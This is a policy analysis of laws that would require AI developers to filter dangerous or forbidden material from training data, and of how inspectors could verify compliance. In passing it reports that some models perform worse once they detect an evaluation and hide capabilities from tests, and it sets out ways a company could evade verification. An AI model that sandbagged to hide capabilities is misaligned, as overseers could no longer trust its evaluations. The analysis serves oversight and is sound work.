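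Both documents require developers to filter their training data. The 2025 standard applies this to all text, images, audio and video used in pretraining or fine-tuning. Developers can choose the method, such as keywords, classifiers or manual checks. The filtering targets "illegal and unhealthy information", which covers 29 of the 31 risks in an appendix. The figures have barely changed between the two versions.

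| Requirement | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Most illegal or unhealthy content allowed in one data source | 5% | 5% |
| Items that people check by hand | 4,000 from the whole corpus | 4,000 of each type of data |
| Share of those that must be clean | 96% | 96% |
| Data that software checks | 10% of the corpus | 10% of each type of data |
| Share of those that must be clean | 98% | 98% |
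| Smallest keyword library | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of the model's sampled answers that must be clean | 90% | 90% |

Developers apply the 5% limit twice, first to a sample before collecting from a source and again to what they have collected. If a source exceeds the limit, they may not use any of it, even the harmless material. But a source can be a single website or an entire open dataset. If a company treated a large web collection as one source, the collection could stay under the limit even if some of its millions of sites exceeded it. The company would then depend on later filtering to catch those sites.

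In 2024, TC260 included the sampling tests among its requirements. The 2025 standard keeps the duty to filter, the 5% limit and the 90% pass rate for answers in its main text, but moves the sampling tests and the keyword library to an appendix of reference methods. It is only a "recommended" national standard, but a company that wants its filing to succeed has good reason to follow it, since its introduction says the standard supports filing and registration.

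The requirement to check 10% of the data is probably the closest any existing rule comes to setting a minimum amount of filtering work, but meeting it would take very little compute. For the imagined company, 10% of the corpus is 2 trillion tokens. A classifier the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance* could process them using about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.0016% of training compute, and a keyword search would use almost none.

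The percentages would also be far too lenient for weapons knowledge. By the earlier estimate from *Deep Ignorance*, about 1% of the documents in an ordinary web corpus contain the biology that the study's filter was meant to remove. If China added that subject to its list, a corpus with none of those documents removed would still be about 99% free of it, which is enough to pass both tests. A limit of 2% or 4% makes sense for material that is common on the web, such as pornography, but it doesn't restrict a subject that was rare to begin with.

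Both sampling tests examine only the text that remains after filtering, so a developer faces no penalty for discarding harmless documents and has a strong incentive to set its thresholds for removal low.

TC260's 2024 document accommodates new methods better than most procedures would, because a company may depart from a requirement if it explains its alternative in detail and proves that the alternative has the same effect. This provision could have allowed token filtering or the deletion of parameters. The document also lets the company carry out the assessment itself, but at least three people in positions of responsibility, including the company's legal representative, must sign the report.

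A broader policy document, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), suggests what Chinese officials now worry about in training data. It lists false and biased content as a risk, which it says is likely to interfere with aligning a model's values and make its output less accurate or even unlawful. It also warns that when developers mix unscreened synthetic data into a corpus, errors build up over successive rounds of training. The framework is meant to build consensus on good practice and sets no figures for filtering.

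### What Chinese inspectors found

The cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security organised inspections of registered models and services throughout 2026. In a statement on 6 December, it said that most operators still focused their safeguards on reducing models' wrong outputs and lacked verifiable controls over where data went and how the company used it.

The bureau said that companies most often gave a false appearance of compliance by buying security equipment they did not use and announcing rules they did not carry out. It warned that if a company cannot prove it has followed its own rules, inspectors may use those rules as evidence of mismanagement. Both failings matter for the design of a filtering law, because a company could meet a duty to spend by buying equipment it never uses, and a duty to have a procedure by writing rules it never follows.

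*China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the companies police inspected had problems with the sources, labelling or use of their training data. One leading developer had left its suppliers to vet and train the people who labelled its data. The police announced no penalties and did not say how many companies they had inspected, as InternetUA also notes. But according to figures *Beijing Daily* published in July, they had already tested more than 1,500 AI applications that year.

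The 60% is weak evidence about filtering, because a company could have been in that group for lacking a dataset licence or not asking users for consent. China's internet regulator pursued failings of this kind in a separate 2026 campaign, whose work on training data concerned copyright, privacy and consent, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). The police inspections do suggest that many companies fall short of detailed data rules even in a country that actively inspects them. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the 2025 standard, had already questioned whether China could enforce the standard's stricter parts while companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so often.

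### A duty to show that the model lacks the ability

The third kind of law would set a standard for the model rather than the corpus. The imagined company might have to show that its model did no better than chance on a confidential virology test, and that it still did badly after government testers had spent $10,000 on fine-tuning it. Any method that achieved this would count, including a blocklist, a token filter or the deletion of parameters, and the company could stop spending once it had passed.

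Whether a model passed would depend heavily on the choice of test. The strongly filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* did no better than chance on the cloze questions but clearly better than chance on multiple choice, so it would pass one reasonable test and fail another. A developer that knew the test could also filter out only the material relevant to its questions and leave in data on related dangers.

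A model might even fail a test on purpose. TC260's framework mentions reports of models that performed worse once they had detected an evaluation. Testers would have to distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that has learned to withhold it, and they could try to do this by fine-tuning the model before the test.

A company with a weak model would meet this duty without filtering any data. The duty would be hardest on frontier developers, whose models might work out part of an answer by reasoning. A company that failed to meet it after spending $200 million on training would also press the regulator for an exception.

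Such a law should stay relevant longer than the others because it doesn't specify a method. But somebody would have to keep writing new questions for the test, because old ones leak onto the web and from there into training data.

### Testing and filtering in Europe and the United States

Anthropic's 2026 policy positions favour testing. In its June policy framework, it asks governments to make developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators, and disclose the results. In a July statement on open-weight models, it called for mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

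The July statement does not call for filtering. It says that whether open models are riskier, and whether developers can reduce the risk, should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". It describes recent research on modular training, the approach GRAM takes, as promising for open models. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in how the law treats open ones, though it denies ever advocating a ban on them.

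A law that required testing but not filtering could still lead some developers to filter. If it let testers do whatever users of an open-weight model can do, the developer of such a model could not pass with refusals and monitors alone, and would probably have to filter.

The European Union requires testing but lets developers choose their safeguards. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must consider risks from CBRN weapons, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they release a model. The code lists filtering and cleaning training data as a possible safeguard, alongside refusal training and monitoring of inputs and outputs.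 It illustrates filtering with data that could give a model bad tendencies, such as records of reasoning that misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Signatories can choose other safeguards if they suit the risk.

The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In the European Commission's template for this summary, developers describe in general terms the steps they took to keep out or remove illegal content, such as images of child abuse. A paper on how a virus spreads between mammals is normally legal, so a developer could complete the template without mentioning whether it had filtered out information about pathogens.

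US federal law appears to contain no duty to filter pretraining data. California comes closest with AB 2013, a disclosure law that took effect in January 2026. Developers must say whether they cleaned or modified their training data and why, but not how well it worked, so a sentence about removing unsafe content would probably be enough to comply.

### What developers disclose voluntarily

Some developers filter for safety without being legally required to, as Moonshot did with its Kimi model. They usually disclose little about it. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b says the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, with a focus on hazardous biological knowledge, and reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. The card gives neither the share of documents removed nor the filters' precision and recall, so a reader cannot tell whether the filtering was closer to the strong filtering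 in *Deep Ignorance* or to Anthropic's much milder version.

Chinese companies disclose even less about safety in general. Nine leading developers released 857 models between 2021 and September 2026, but researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, according to research by the firm SemiAnalysis that Reuters reported and China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) cites. Only nine of those results were available by the day of release. The count covers safety tests, not data filtering, and the companies may have tested in private. But a developer that doesn't publish safety results is unlikely to publish what it filtered out of its training data.

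Regulators' statements are no more specific. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that the internet regulator said services including Doubao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training content, but does not say what the services removed.

A duty to disclose would be milder than any of the three duties above, and would make each of them easier to design. The developer would have to state what subject it filtered for, what share of the text it removed, the filter's error rates on real web pages, how much compute it used, and how filtering changed a trained model. Companies might reasonably want to withhold the blocklist, since it would help anyone looking for dangerous terms to search for, but the error rates would reveal much less.

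### Who chooses the forbidden subjects

Every version of the rule needs a list of what models may not learn. In the appendix to China's 2025 standard, for example, the list begins with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, followed by harm to the national image and threats to national unity. It also includes terrorism, pornography, discrimination and violations of privacy. One entry covers any other content that laws and regulations prohibit, so the government can extend the list without revising the standard.

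China's rules give much less attention to dangerous science. In a 2024 document, TC260 told companies to pay attention to the long-term risk that AI might deceive people, copy itself, or help someone make biological or chemical weapons. But the list of 31 risks used in the sampling tests does not mention weapons, in either that document or its successor. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that a revised governance framework of September 2025 gave more attention to CBRN misuse, while the Communist Party continued to focus on the content of information. So far, the numerical limits address the content of information.

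In its introduction to a draft Chinese standard on pretraining data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, CSET explains that the draft's idea of safety includes both protecting people from physical harm and censoring criticism of Party rule. In July 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*, China's internet regulator sent auditors to companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot. They reviewed the training data and asked the models about Xi Jinping.

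It is easier for users to notice that a subject has been filtered out than that a viewpoint has. A model that has read nothing about pathogens will answer questions about them badly, and users can often notice. TC260's rules do not allow such ignorance about politics. They require a set of at least 500 questions that a model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those sampled. If critical accounts are missing from its corpus, the model will answer fluently from the others, and a user who has read only those answers cannot tell that anything is missing.

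Who writes the list does not fully determine what gets filtered. Employees of Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the ministry's police later carried out inspections. The state names the risk categories, but companies compile their own keyword libraries, with at least 200 words for each political or similar risk. A company that fears an inspection therefore decides for itself how broadly to interpret each category.

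The same system would meet more resistance in a democracy. A US statute that barred developers from using lawfully published research because of its subject would probably be challenged under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A ban based on Skladany's list would be especially hard to defend, because the list consists of behavioural science that universities teach openly and consumer advocates use to expose manipulation. A narrow ban on methods for enhancing pathogens would be easier to defend. Governments already control some technical information on security grounds, and US law has restricted data on nuclear weapon design since 1946.

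Even the narrow list would require someone to decide which useful science to filter out. Virologists know best which methods are dangerous, but they may prefer a short list because they also need those methods for vaccines, while security officials may prefer a long one because the lost research would not be theirs. Publishing the list would let scientists contest its entries, but a detailed version would also show an attacker what to study. Legislators could publish the broad categories and leave the exact terms to a confidential panel, with a right of appeal for researchers. The public would then have to trust the panel not to add subjects of its own, since outsiders could not read the list.

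## Whether compliance could be verified

An inspector who wanted to know whether a company had obeyed a filtering law could check four claims:

- The company used the required compute.
- It used that compute for filtering.
- The text it removed stayed out of training, including the later stages.
- The finished model lacks the knowledge.

A minimum-compute rule covers only the compute used for filtering, so a company could prove that it had complied and still release a model containing all the information legislators wanted to keep out of it.

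### Whether the company used the compute

Most of the evidence would come from the company: logs from the software that assigns jobs to chips, electricity readings, and bills from cloud providers. An inspector who knows the size of the classifier and the amount of text can calculate how many FLOP the scan should have taken and check whether the records roughly agree.

Signed records would be better evidence. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements that tie a model file to the versions of the data and code used to produce it, the type of chip, and the start and end times of the run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would sign measurements of their own work. A signature shows who made a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record was accurate, so a measurement signed by a chip is stronger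 evidence than a log signed by the company.

The law would also have to define what counts toward the required minimum. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends that developers count every calculation their hardware ran, even unnecessary ones such as multiplications by zero. But its recommendations are for compute thresholds, where a developer gains by reporting too little. The paper's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million but left out the cost of the model used to teach it. Under a minimum, a developer gains by reporting too much, so counting unnecessary calculations would reward developers for wasting compute.

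The paper's call for itemised, auditable reports suits a minimum better. Under a threshold, a company would have to justify its claim that an activity only reduces risk before leaving it out of the total. A minimum could require the same justification before the company counts the activity, which would exclude most quality filtering. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether one scan can count towards several models.

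Companies might also exaggerate how much compute they used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes three ways to do so. A developer could claim to have run a job more often than it did, submit code padded with calculations that it never ran, or declare a job whose results it can predict without running the whole model. Inspectors could look for duplicate jobs, examine the code, and ask for intermediate results. According to the paper, padded code is the hardest of the three to detect. None of these checks would catch a company that actually ran useless calculations.

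Inspectors would struggle to detect such a small share of a company's compute with meters. If they estimated a data centre's total compute from its electricity use and were wrong by 2%, the error would be twice as large as a 1% filtering minimum. Metering the filtering chips separately would help, but filtering can leave chips idle for much of the time, as it probably did in *Deep Ignorance*, so electricity use and chip-hours are unreliable measures of FLOP.

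### Whether the compute went to filtering

An inspector can rerun part of the filtering to check that the company did it. The company first hands over hashes of its corpus, its classifier and its table of scores. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so the company can't substitute different files later. The inspector then picks documents at random, runs the classifier on them and compares the results with the table.

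The inspector should compare the classifier's scores rather than its keep-or-remove decisions. If the filter removes 1% of documents, a company that skipped the scan and marked every document "keep" would be right 99% of the time, and an inspector who checked 100 documents would have a 37% chance of finding no discrepancy. Guessing that a document scored 0.0137 without running the classifier is much harder. The inspector would have to allow for tiny differences in scores, because different chips round numbers differently.

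This check takes very little compute. If the company skipped 1% of the corpus and invented the scores, a random sample of 300 documents would include at least one skipped document 95% of the time. Scoring 300 documents takes about 11 seconds on one H100 at the speed Idahl and colleagues reported for their 4-billion-parameter classifier.

But matching scores show only that the company ran the classifier at least once. If a company claimed to have met its compute minimum by running the same classifier seven times, the scores would be the same as if it had run it once, so the inspector would have to rely on the logs for evidence of the other six runs.

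A filter could pass both checks and still be useless, even if the company built it in good faith. For example, a company could train a 25-billion-parameter classifier only on textbook passages about dangerous viruses. The classifier could scan every document, use the required compute and give the same scores when the inspector reruns it, yet miss most lecture notes, forum posts and theses on the subject. It would pass because both checks compare what the company did with what it said it did. Anthropic's two-step filter, which failed to reduce a model's weapons knowledge, would presumably have passed too.

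The inspector needs independently labelled documents to detect a useless filter. Specialists could collect 1,000 real web pages that the law covers, and the inspector could run the company's classifier on them after the company had handed over the classifier's hash. If the classifier caught 950, its recall on pages of that kind would be about 95%. The specialists' time would cost far more than the compute, and the test would not measure recall on kinds of page they hadn't thought to include.

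### What a clean sample proves

The inspector can also look for unwanted text in the filtered corpus. If a share p of its documents is unwanted, the chance that n random documents include none of them is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

If specialists read 4,000 random documents, the number in China's manual check, and find nothing unwanted, the inspector can be 95% confident that p, the share of unwanted documents, is below 3/4,000, or 0.075%. A corpus of ten billion documents could still contain up to 7.5 million unwanted ones.

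| Random documents read, none unwanted | Upper limit on unwanted share | Unwanted documents still possible in ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 7.5 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1,000 |

*Deep Ignorance* estimated that about 1% of the documents in an unfiltered web corpus contain the biology its filter targeted. That would be 100 million documents in ten billion, so a filter that left 7.5 million of them would have a recall of 92.5%. A clean sample of 4,000 documents therefore rules out a very poor filter, but it can't distinguish a recall of 93% from 99.99%. The difference could be important if larger models can learn a dangerous skill from a few documents.

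Larger samples soon become impractical for people to read. At a minute per document, 250 people would need a year to read 30 million. A classifier could read them in hours, but the result would depend on that classifier's recall. The unwanted documents still in the corpus are the ones the company's filter missed, and a classifier trained on similar examples would probably miss many of them too.

Inspectors can search more efficiently by looking where unwanted text is most likely to be. Suppose a classifier of a different design flags 10 million of the 10 billion documents. If specialists read 4,000 of those at random and find nothing unwanted, the flagged group probably contains fewer than 7,500 unwanted documents. This result doesn't cover the other 99.9% of the corpus, so inspectors would also need to sample that at random.

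It is easier to check whether the company removed too much than whether it removed too little. A random sample of 400 removed documents is enough to estimate precision (the share of removed documents that should have been removed) to within about five percentage points.

### Whether the removed text stayed out of training

Even if a company shows an inspector a clean corpus, it may have trained its model on a different one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that developers keep a transcript of each training run, so that an inspector can rerun a few segments and compare the results. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed this idea into a procedure called proof-of-training-data:

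1. Before training, the developer hashes every document and combines the hashes into a random seed, s = H(H(d_1) ∘ H(d_2) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ r). Here H is the hash function, d_1 to d_a are the documents, ∘ joins its inputs end to end, and r is a number that the developer chooses.
2. Public formulas turn the seed into the model's starting weights and the order of the documents.
3. The developer trains the model and regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that moment.
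4. The developer gives the inspector the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.
5. The inspector recalculates the seed and confirms that the starting weights and the order match it.
6. The inspector tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the text that came just before it.
7. The inspector looks for unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints, then retrains the suspicious segments and some random ones.

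The seed stops a developer from inventing a compliant dataset after training, because changing a single character in one document changes the seed and therefore the order of training. The saved checkpoints would then no longer match the declared order.

The memorisation test relies on a model briefly becoming better at predicting text it has just trained on. For a given document and checkpoint, the test subtracts the loss on the document from the average loss on held-out text. In experiments with GPT-2 and other small models, this difference was on average greatest at the checkpoint immediately after the model had trained on the document. A checkpoint that the developer had made up, for example by averaging two others, did not show this pattern.

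When the inspector samples 1% of the documents, the memorisation and seed checks take about 1.3% as much compute as training, not counting any retraining. That is more than a developer would have to spend on filtering under a 1% minimum.

The procedure assumes that the inspector can see the data, weights and code, and has hardware that can approximately reproduce the training. Choi and colleagues describe it as an opening proposal and do not prove that it is secure. It does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates that data during training and nobody can hash it in advance. A company could therefore follow the procedure throughout pretraining and then reintroduce the filtered subject during reinforcement learning.

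The main weakness for a filtering law is that a company can train on extra documents it never declared. The memorisation test can't find them, because the inspector doesn't know what to test for. Retraining a segment can expose them. In an experiment with GPT-2, Choi and colleagues added code equal to 5% of a segment's data, and the retrained weights were noticeably different. But they acknowledge that a developer could escape detection by adding a modest amount of text to a few segments. Even very small amounts can matter. The 305 million tokens that partly restored biothreat knowledge in *Deep Ignorance* would be 0.0015% of a 20-trillion-token corpus.

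Newer methods rerun training more precisely, mostly to check fine-tuning that a customer has outsourced to a company it doesn't trust. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradients from the original training with those from a rerun, allowing for small differences between types of chip. In the paper's tests, a provider that adapted its cheating to each check got past proof-of-training-data and two other methods in at least one setting each. It did not get past the paper's own method, which took 14.3% more compute than unverified training.

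In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) reproduced 2,100 steps of fine-tuning bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Exact agreement is very useful to an auditor, because even one undeclared document would change the result of any step that included it. However, they fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, which is much easier to reproduce than pretraining on tens of thousands of chips.

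Even with exact agreement, the inspector has to rerun the right steps. If k of N steps are bad and the inspector reruns s of them at random, the chance of picking at least one bad step is

1 − C(N − k, s) ÷ C(N, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 200 steps and 10 reruns, Xia and colleagues calculate a 5% chance of finding a single bad step, 23% for five and 41% for ten.

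Undeclared data is harder to detect in a long training run. Suppose a company trains on 20 trillion tokens in a million steps and puts 305 million undeclared tokens into 15 consecutive steps. If the inspector reruns 1% of the steps at random, the chance of picking at least one of the 15 is about 14%. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to rerun about 18%. Checking steps with unusual records first may help, but it can also mislead the inspector. In one test by Xia and colleagues, only 1 of 15 skipped updates was among the steps that looked most unusual.

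Rerunning training steps shows that the declared data produced the model, but not that the data were free of harmful material. Xia and colleagues explicitly leave harmful data that the provider has declared out of scope, so an inspector would still have to sample the corpus to check for it.

### Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

Some chips can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read or change. The chip also signs a statement of which software it loaded. A company could run its filter in one of these environments and produce a signed hash of the filtered corpus. It could then train in another that accepted only data with that hash.

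With well-configured software, confidential computing slows filtering slightly and training more. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the slowdown on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Running a finished model, such as a classifier that filters data, was about 1–3% slower with well-configured software and 30–40% slower without it. Training was 10–13% slower, or 24% slower with a less precise number format called FP8. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, but academic results are fairly similar. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that running models was 4–8% slower on the older H100.

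In the earlier example, a $200 million training run had a 1% filtering minimum of $2 million. Sealing the filter would add perhaps $20,000 to $60,000. Sealing the training would add $20 million or more, at least ten times the cost of the filtering. Sealing the training could add much more on a large cluster, because Asad and Grunseid tested only one server and warn that moving sealed data between servers is harder.

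Signed hardware statements identify which program ran but not how well it filters, so a useless filter would still pass. The hardware itself may not be secure either. Asad and Grunseid assumed it was and measured only speed. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a substantial but narrowing gap remains between today's commercial systems and ones that could withstand a state with physical access to the chips.

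Zero-knowledge proofs, which rely on mathematics instead of special hardware, let a company prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. In principle, a company could prove that it had trained on a particular filtered corpus while keeping both the corpus and the weights secret.

These proofs take far too much compute to be used for pretraining. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a 10-million-parameter image-recognition network. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about half a year, even if GPT-2 were no larger than that network.

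Proving how a model was fine-tuned is easier when the fine-tuning changes only a small set of added weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each step takes 17 to 31 seconds, and that an inspector can check each proof on a laptop in about 8 milliseconds. Proving a run of 10,000 steps would take two to four days. A law could require such proofs for the fine-tuning a company declares, but they would not reveal undeclared fine-tuning.

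### Looking for traces of the text in the model

An inspector with no access to the training records might check the finished model for traces of text that should have been removed, using membership inference, a method for estimating whether a model trained on a particular document. A model usually predicts text it trained on slightly better than similar text it didn't, but the difference is small for a document that appeared only once among billions.

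The strongest methods for testing whether a document was in the training data compare the model with reference models trained on different samples of the data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a document from the training data scores higher than one from outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing. In ordinary training conditions the AUC never reached 0.7, even with 128 reference models per test, which is more than anyone could afford to train for a frontier model.

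Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested membership inference under almost ideal conditions. They repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with published training data. For this run, they made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and added one from each pair, chosen at random, to the data. The original model, trained on otherwise identical data, served as the reference. With false alarms limited to 1%, a simple comparison of the two models caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents that the model had seen once. A refined score with a separate threshold for each source of text raised this to 31.4%. Methods without a reference model did little better than guessing.

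These error rates would make accusations about single documents unreliable. Suppose a company said it had removed a million documents but secretly trained on 1,000 of them. The simple comparison would flag about 38 of those 1,000, along with about 10,000 that were not used in training.

Inspectors can learn more from a collection of documents than from a single one. Banaei and colleagues found that 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 14 pairs with a separately trained reference model and 87 with the published checkpoint from before that stage of training. The inspector would therefore need a closely related model, which usually only the developer has, and similar documents that were certainly not used to train the model being inspected.

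Repetition also makes detection easier. Most papers became detectable once the model had seen them four to eight times. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) finds that membership inference works much better on fine-tuned models than on pretrained ones, which might help inspectors catch a company that restores a subject through fine-tuning.

A canary is a unique string of characters that somebody puts into a document before publishing it, to make the document easier to trace. If a model can complete the string, it has almost certainly trained on a copy of the document. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, suggest putting canaries into particularly dangerous data. A careful developer could also search for the string and leave out every file that contains it.

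If the model can't complete the canary string, that proves little, because it may have seen the document too few times to memorise the string or trained on a copy without it. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes canaries that readers would not notice, partly because ordinary membership inference is so weak. Its estimates of how easily inspectors could detect these canaries come from earlier research on membership inference. Canaries can't help with papers that are already online without them.

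An inspector could combine canaries with matched pairs to test a filter on the open web. Specialists would write pairs of harmless documents that resemble forbidden ones closely enough that the filter should remove them. The inspector would then publish one document from each pair, chosen at random. If the trained model predicted the published documents better than the unpublished ones, the filter would have missed some of them. If it didn't, the result would be ambiguous, because the company might never have collected those pages.

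### Whether the model lacks the knowledge

Testing the finished model is the most direct way to find out whether filtering worked. The least expensive test is a set of multiple-choice questions, which an inspector can run in minutes, but the questions must stay secret and cover more than the company expected. Specialists can also question the model about practical problems, such as why an experiment has failed, and find knowledge that a fixed test misses. This takes days of scarce expert time, and if they find nothing, other specialists might still find something.

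Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and a model that does not output information it has learned will pass a test meant to show that it lacks that information. Choi and colleagues warned in 2023 that developers can hide a model's capabilities from such tests.

Fine-tuning makes hidden knowledge easier to find. An inspector could divide a list of facts about a subject into two halves, fine-tune the model on texts containing only one half, and test it on the other. If its score on the untrained half jumps after a few steps, those facts were probably already in the model but suppressed. If it improves only on the half used for training, the other facts were probably absent. The inspector should run the same test on an unfiltered model of similar size, because some improvement may come from learning the style of the questions.

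Fine-tuning also shows how much effort someone would need to restore the knowledge. For a frontier model, the compute for a short run might cost a few thousand dollars, probably less than paying the specialists who prepare the texts and questions. The inspector would need the weights, or permission to fine-tune the model on the company's servers.

Tests of a trained model can contradict a company's records. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues studied OpenAI's gpt-oss models in 2025 and found the company's filtering ineffective. An inspector who had checked only whether the company ran a filter would have had no reason to object.

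A company that doesn't want to hand over its weights might be able to prove a test result instead. In Liang and colleagues' method, the company first commits to its weights with something like a hash. The inspector then chooses the test passages, and the company produces a zero-knowledge proof of the model's loss on them. The inspector learns how well the model predicts, for example, a passage about virology without seeing the weights, and the company can't adjust the model after seeing the passage.

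Liang and colleagues added up separate benchmarks of the main components and got a total of 41 to 59 seconds for a proof covering 512 tokens with models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds with a model of 13 billion. Nobody has published results for a frontier model. The proof would show that the loss was high but not why. A company could have trained the model to predict virology badly while leaving the knowledge recoverable, so the inspector would still want to fine-tune the model to check.

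Testing a model can't show that its developer filtered the pretraining data, and it gives no assurance about subjects the tests left out. Sampling the corpus helps with those subjects, because an inspector can look for kinds of dangerous text that nobody thought to test for.

### Access to secret data

Most of these checks require data that companies keep secret. A training corpus is commercially valuable, and it may contain personal information or copyrighted books that could lead to a lawsuit. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* assumes that developers would probably refuse to reveal their data, weights and settings. Hausenloy and colleagues would require developers above some threshold to disclose their pretraining and fine-tuning datasets to an outside evaluator. They point out that data are easier to hide than chips. The text of a 20-trillion-token corpus, at less than about 100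 terabytes, would fit on a handful of hard drives.

The inspector could work on an offline computer that both sides trust. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer might need to give the inspector only hashes directly, and supply the full data and weights inside that secure computer. An approved program could then pick the random samples, rerun the classifier and release only the results. Specialists would still have to read some documents, but a few thousand random web pages reveal much less about a company's methods than the whole corpus does.

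The removed documents need more protection than the rest, but the inspector must examine some of them to judge the filter. The inspector should study them where the company already keeps them, without copying them. If the company has deleted them, the inspector could reconstruct a sample by running the filter again on the original web pages, if the company has kept a list of those pages.

### Cooperative companies, reluctant companies and foreign states

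With a cooperative company, the inspector mostly looks for honest mistakes. The company can share its error rates, explain why it chose its threshold and let specialists try out the classifier. Sampling and fine-tuning tests then reveal a lot for the effort they take, because nobody is trying to defeat them. Proofs of training take a lot of resources and add little.

A reluctant company might do the minimum and reveal as little as possible, so the inspector would need legal powers to demand records and interview staff, with penalties for false statements. It also becomes more important that the company hand over hashes of its corpus, classifier and model before it learns which documents the inspector will sample or which questions the model will face. The company should also declare its later stages of training.

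Employees may be the best source of evidence about undeclared training. An engineer who helped add forbidden data to a model knows what inspecting the declared data could not reveal. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but uncertain in effect, because the programmes depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

A foreign state could falsify its records, alter its hardware and punish whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking the computing that a state has declared and making sure that it has no large undeclared computing. They propose six layers of evidence:

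- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signals such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They conclude that states could eventually verify each other's compliance, but that states will probably be able to evade the layers based on chips and devices until much more research and testing is done.

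Even a complete version of this system would be poorly suited to verifying a filtering rule. Baker and colleagues designed it for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, but restoring a frontier model's knowledge of a removed subject might take only about 1,500 chip-hours, which 64 chips could provide in a day. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that to show a data centre had not done this, a state would need verifiable records of almost everything that ran there. Those records would not cover other data centres.

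Open-weight models from abroad are easier to check. An inspector can download the model, prompt it and fine-tune it without the developer's help. These tests would show what users could get from the released model, but not whether the developer had filtered the training data or kept a more knowledgeable version for itself.
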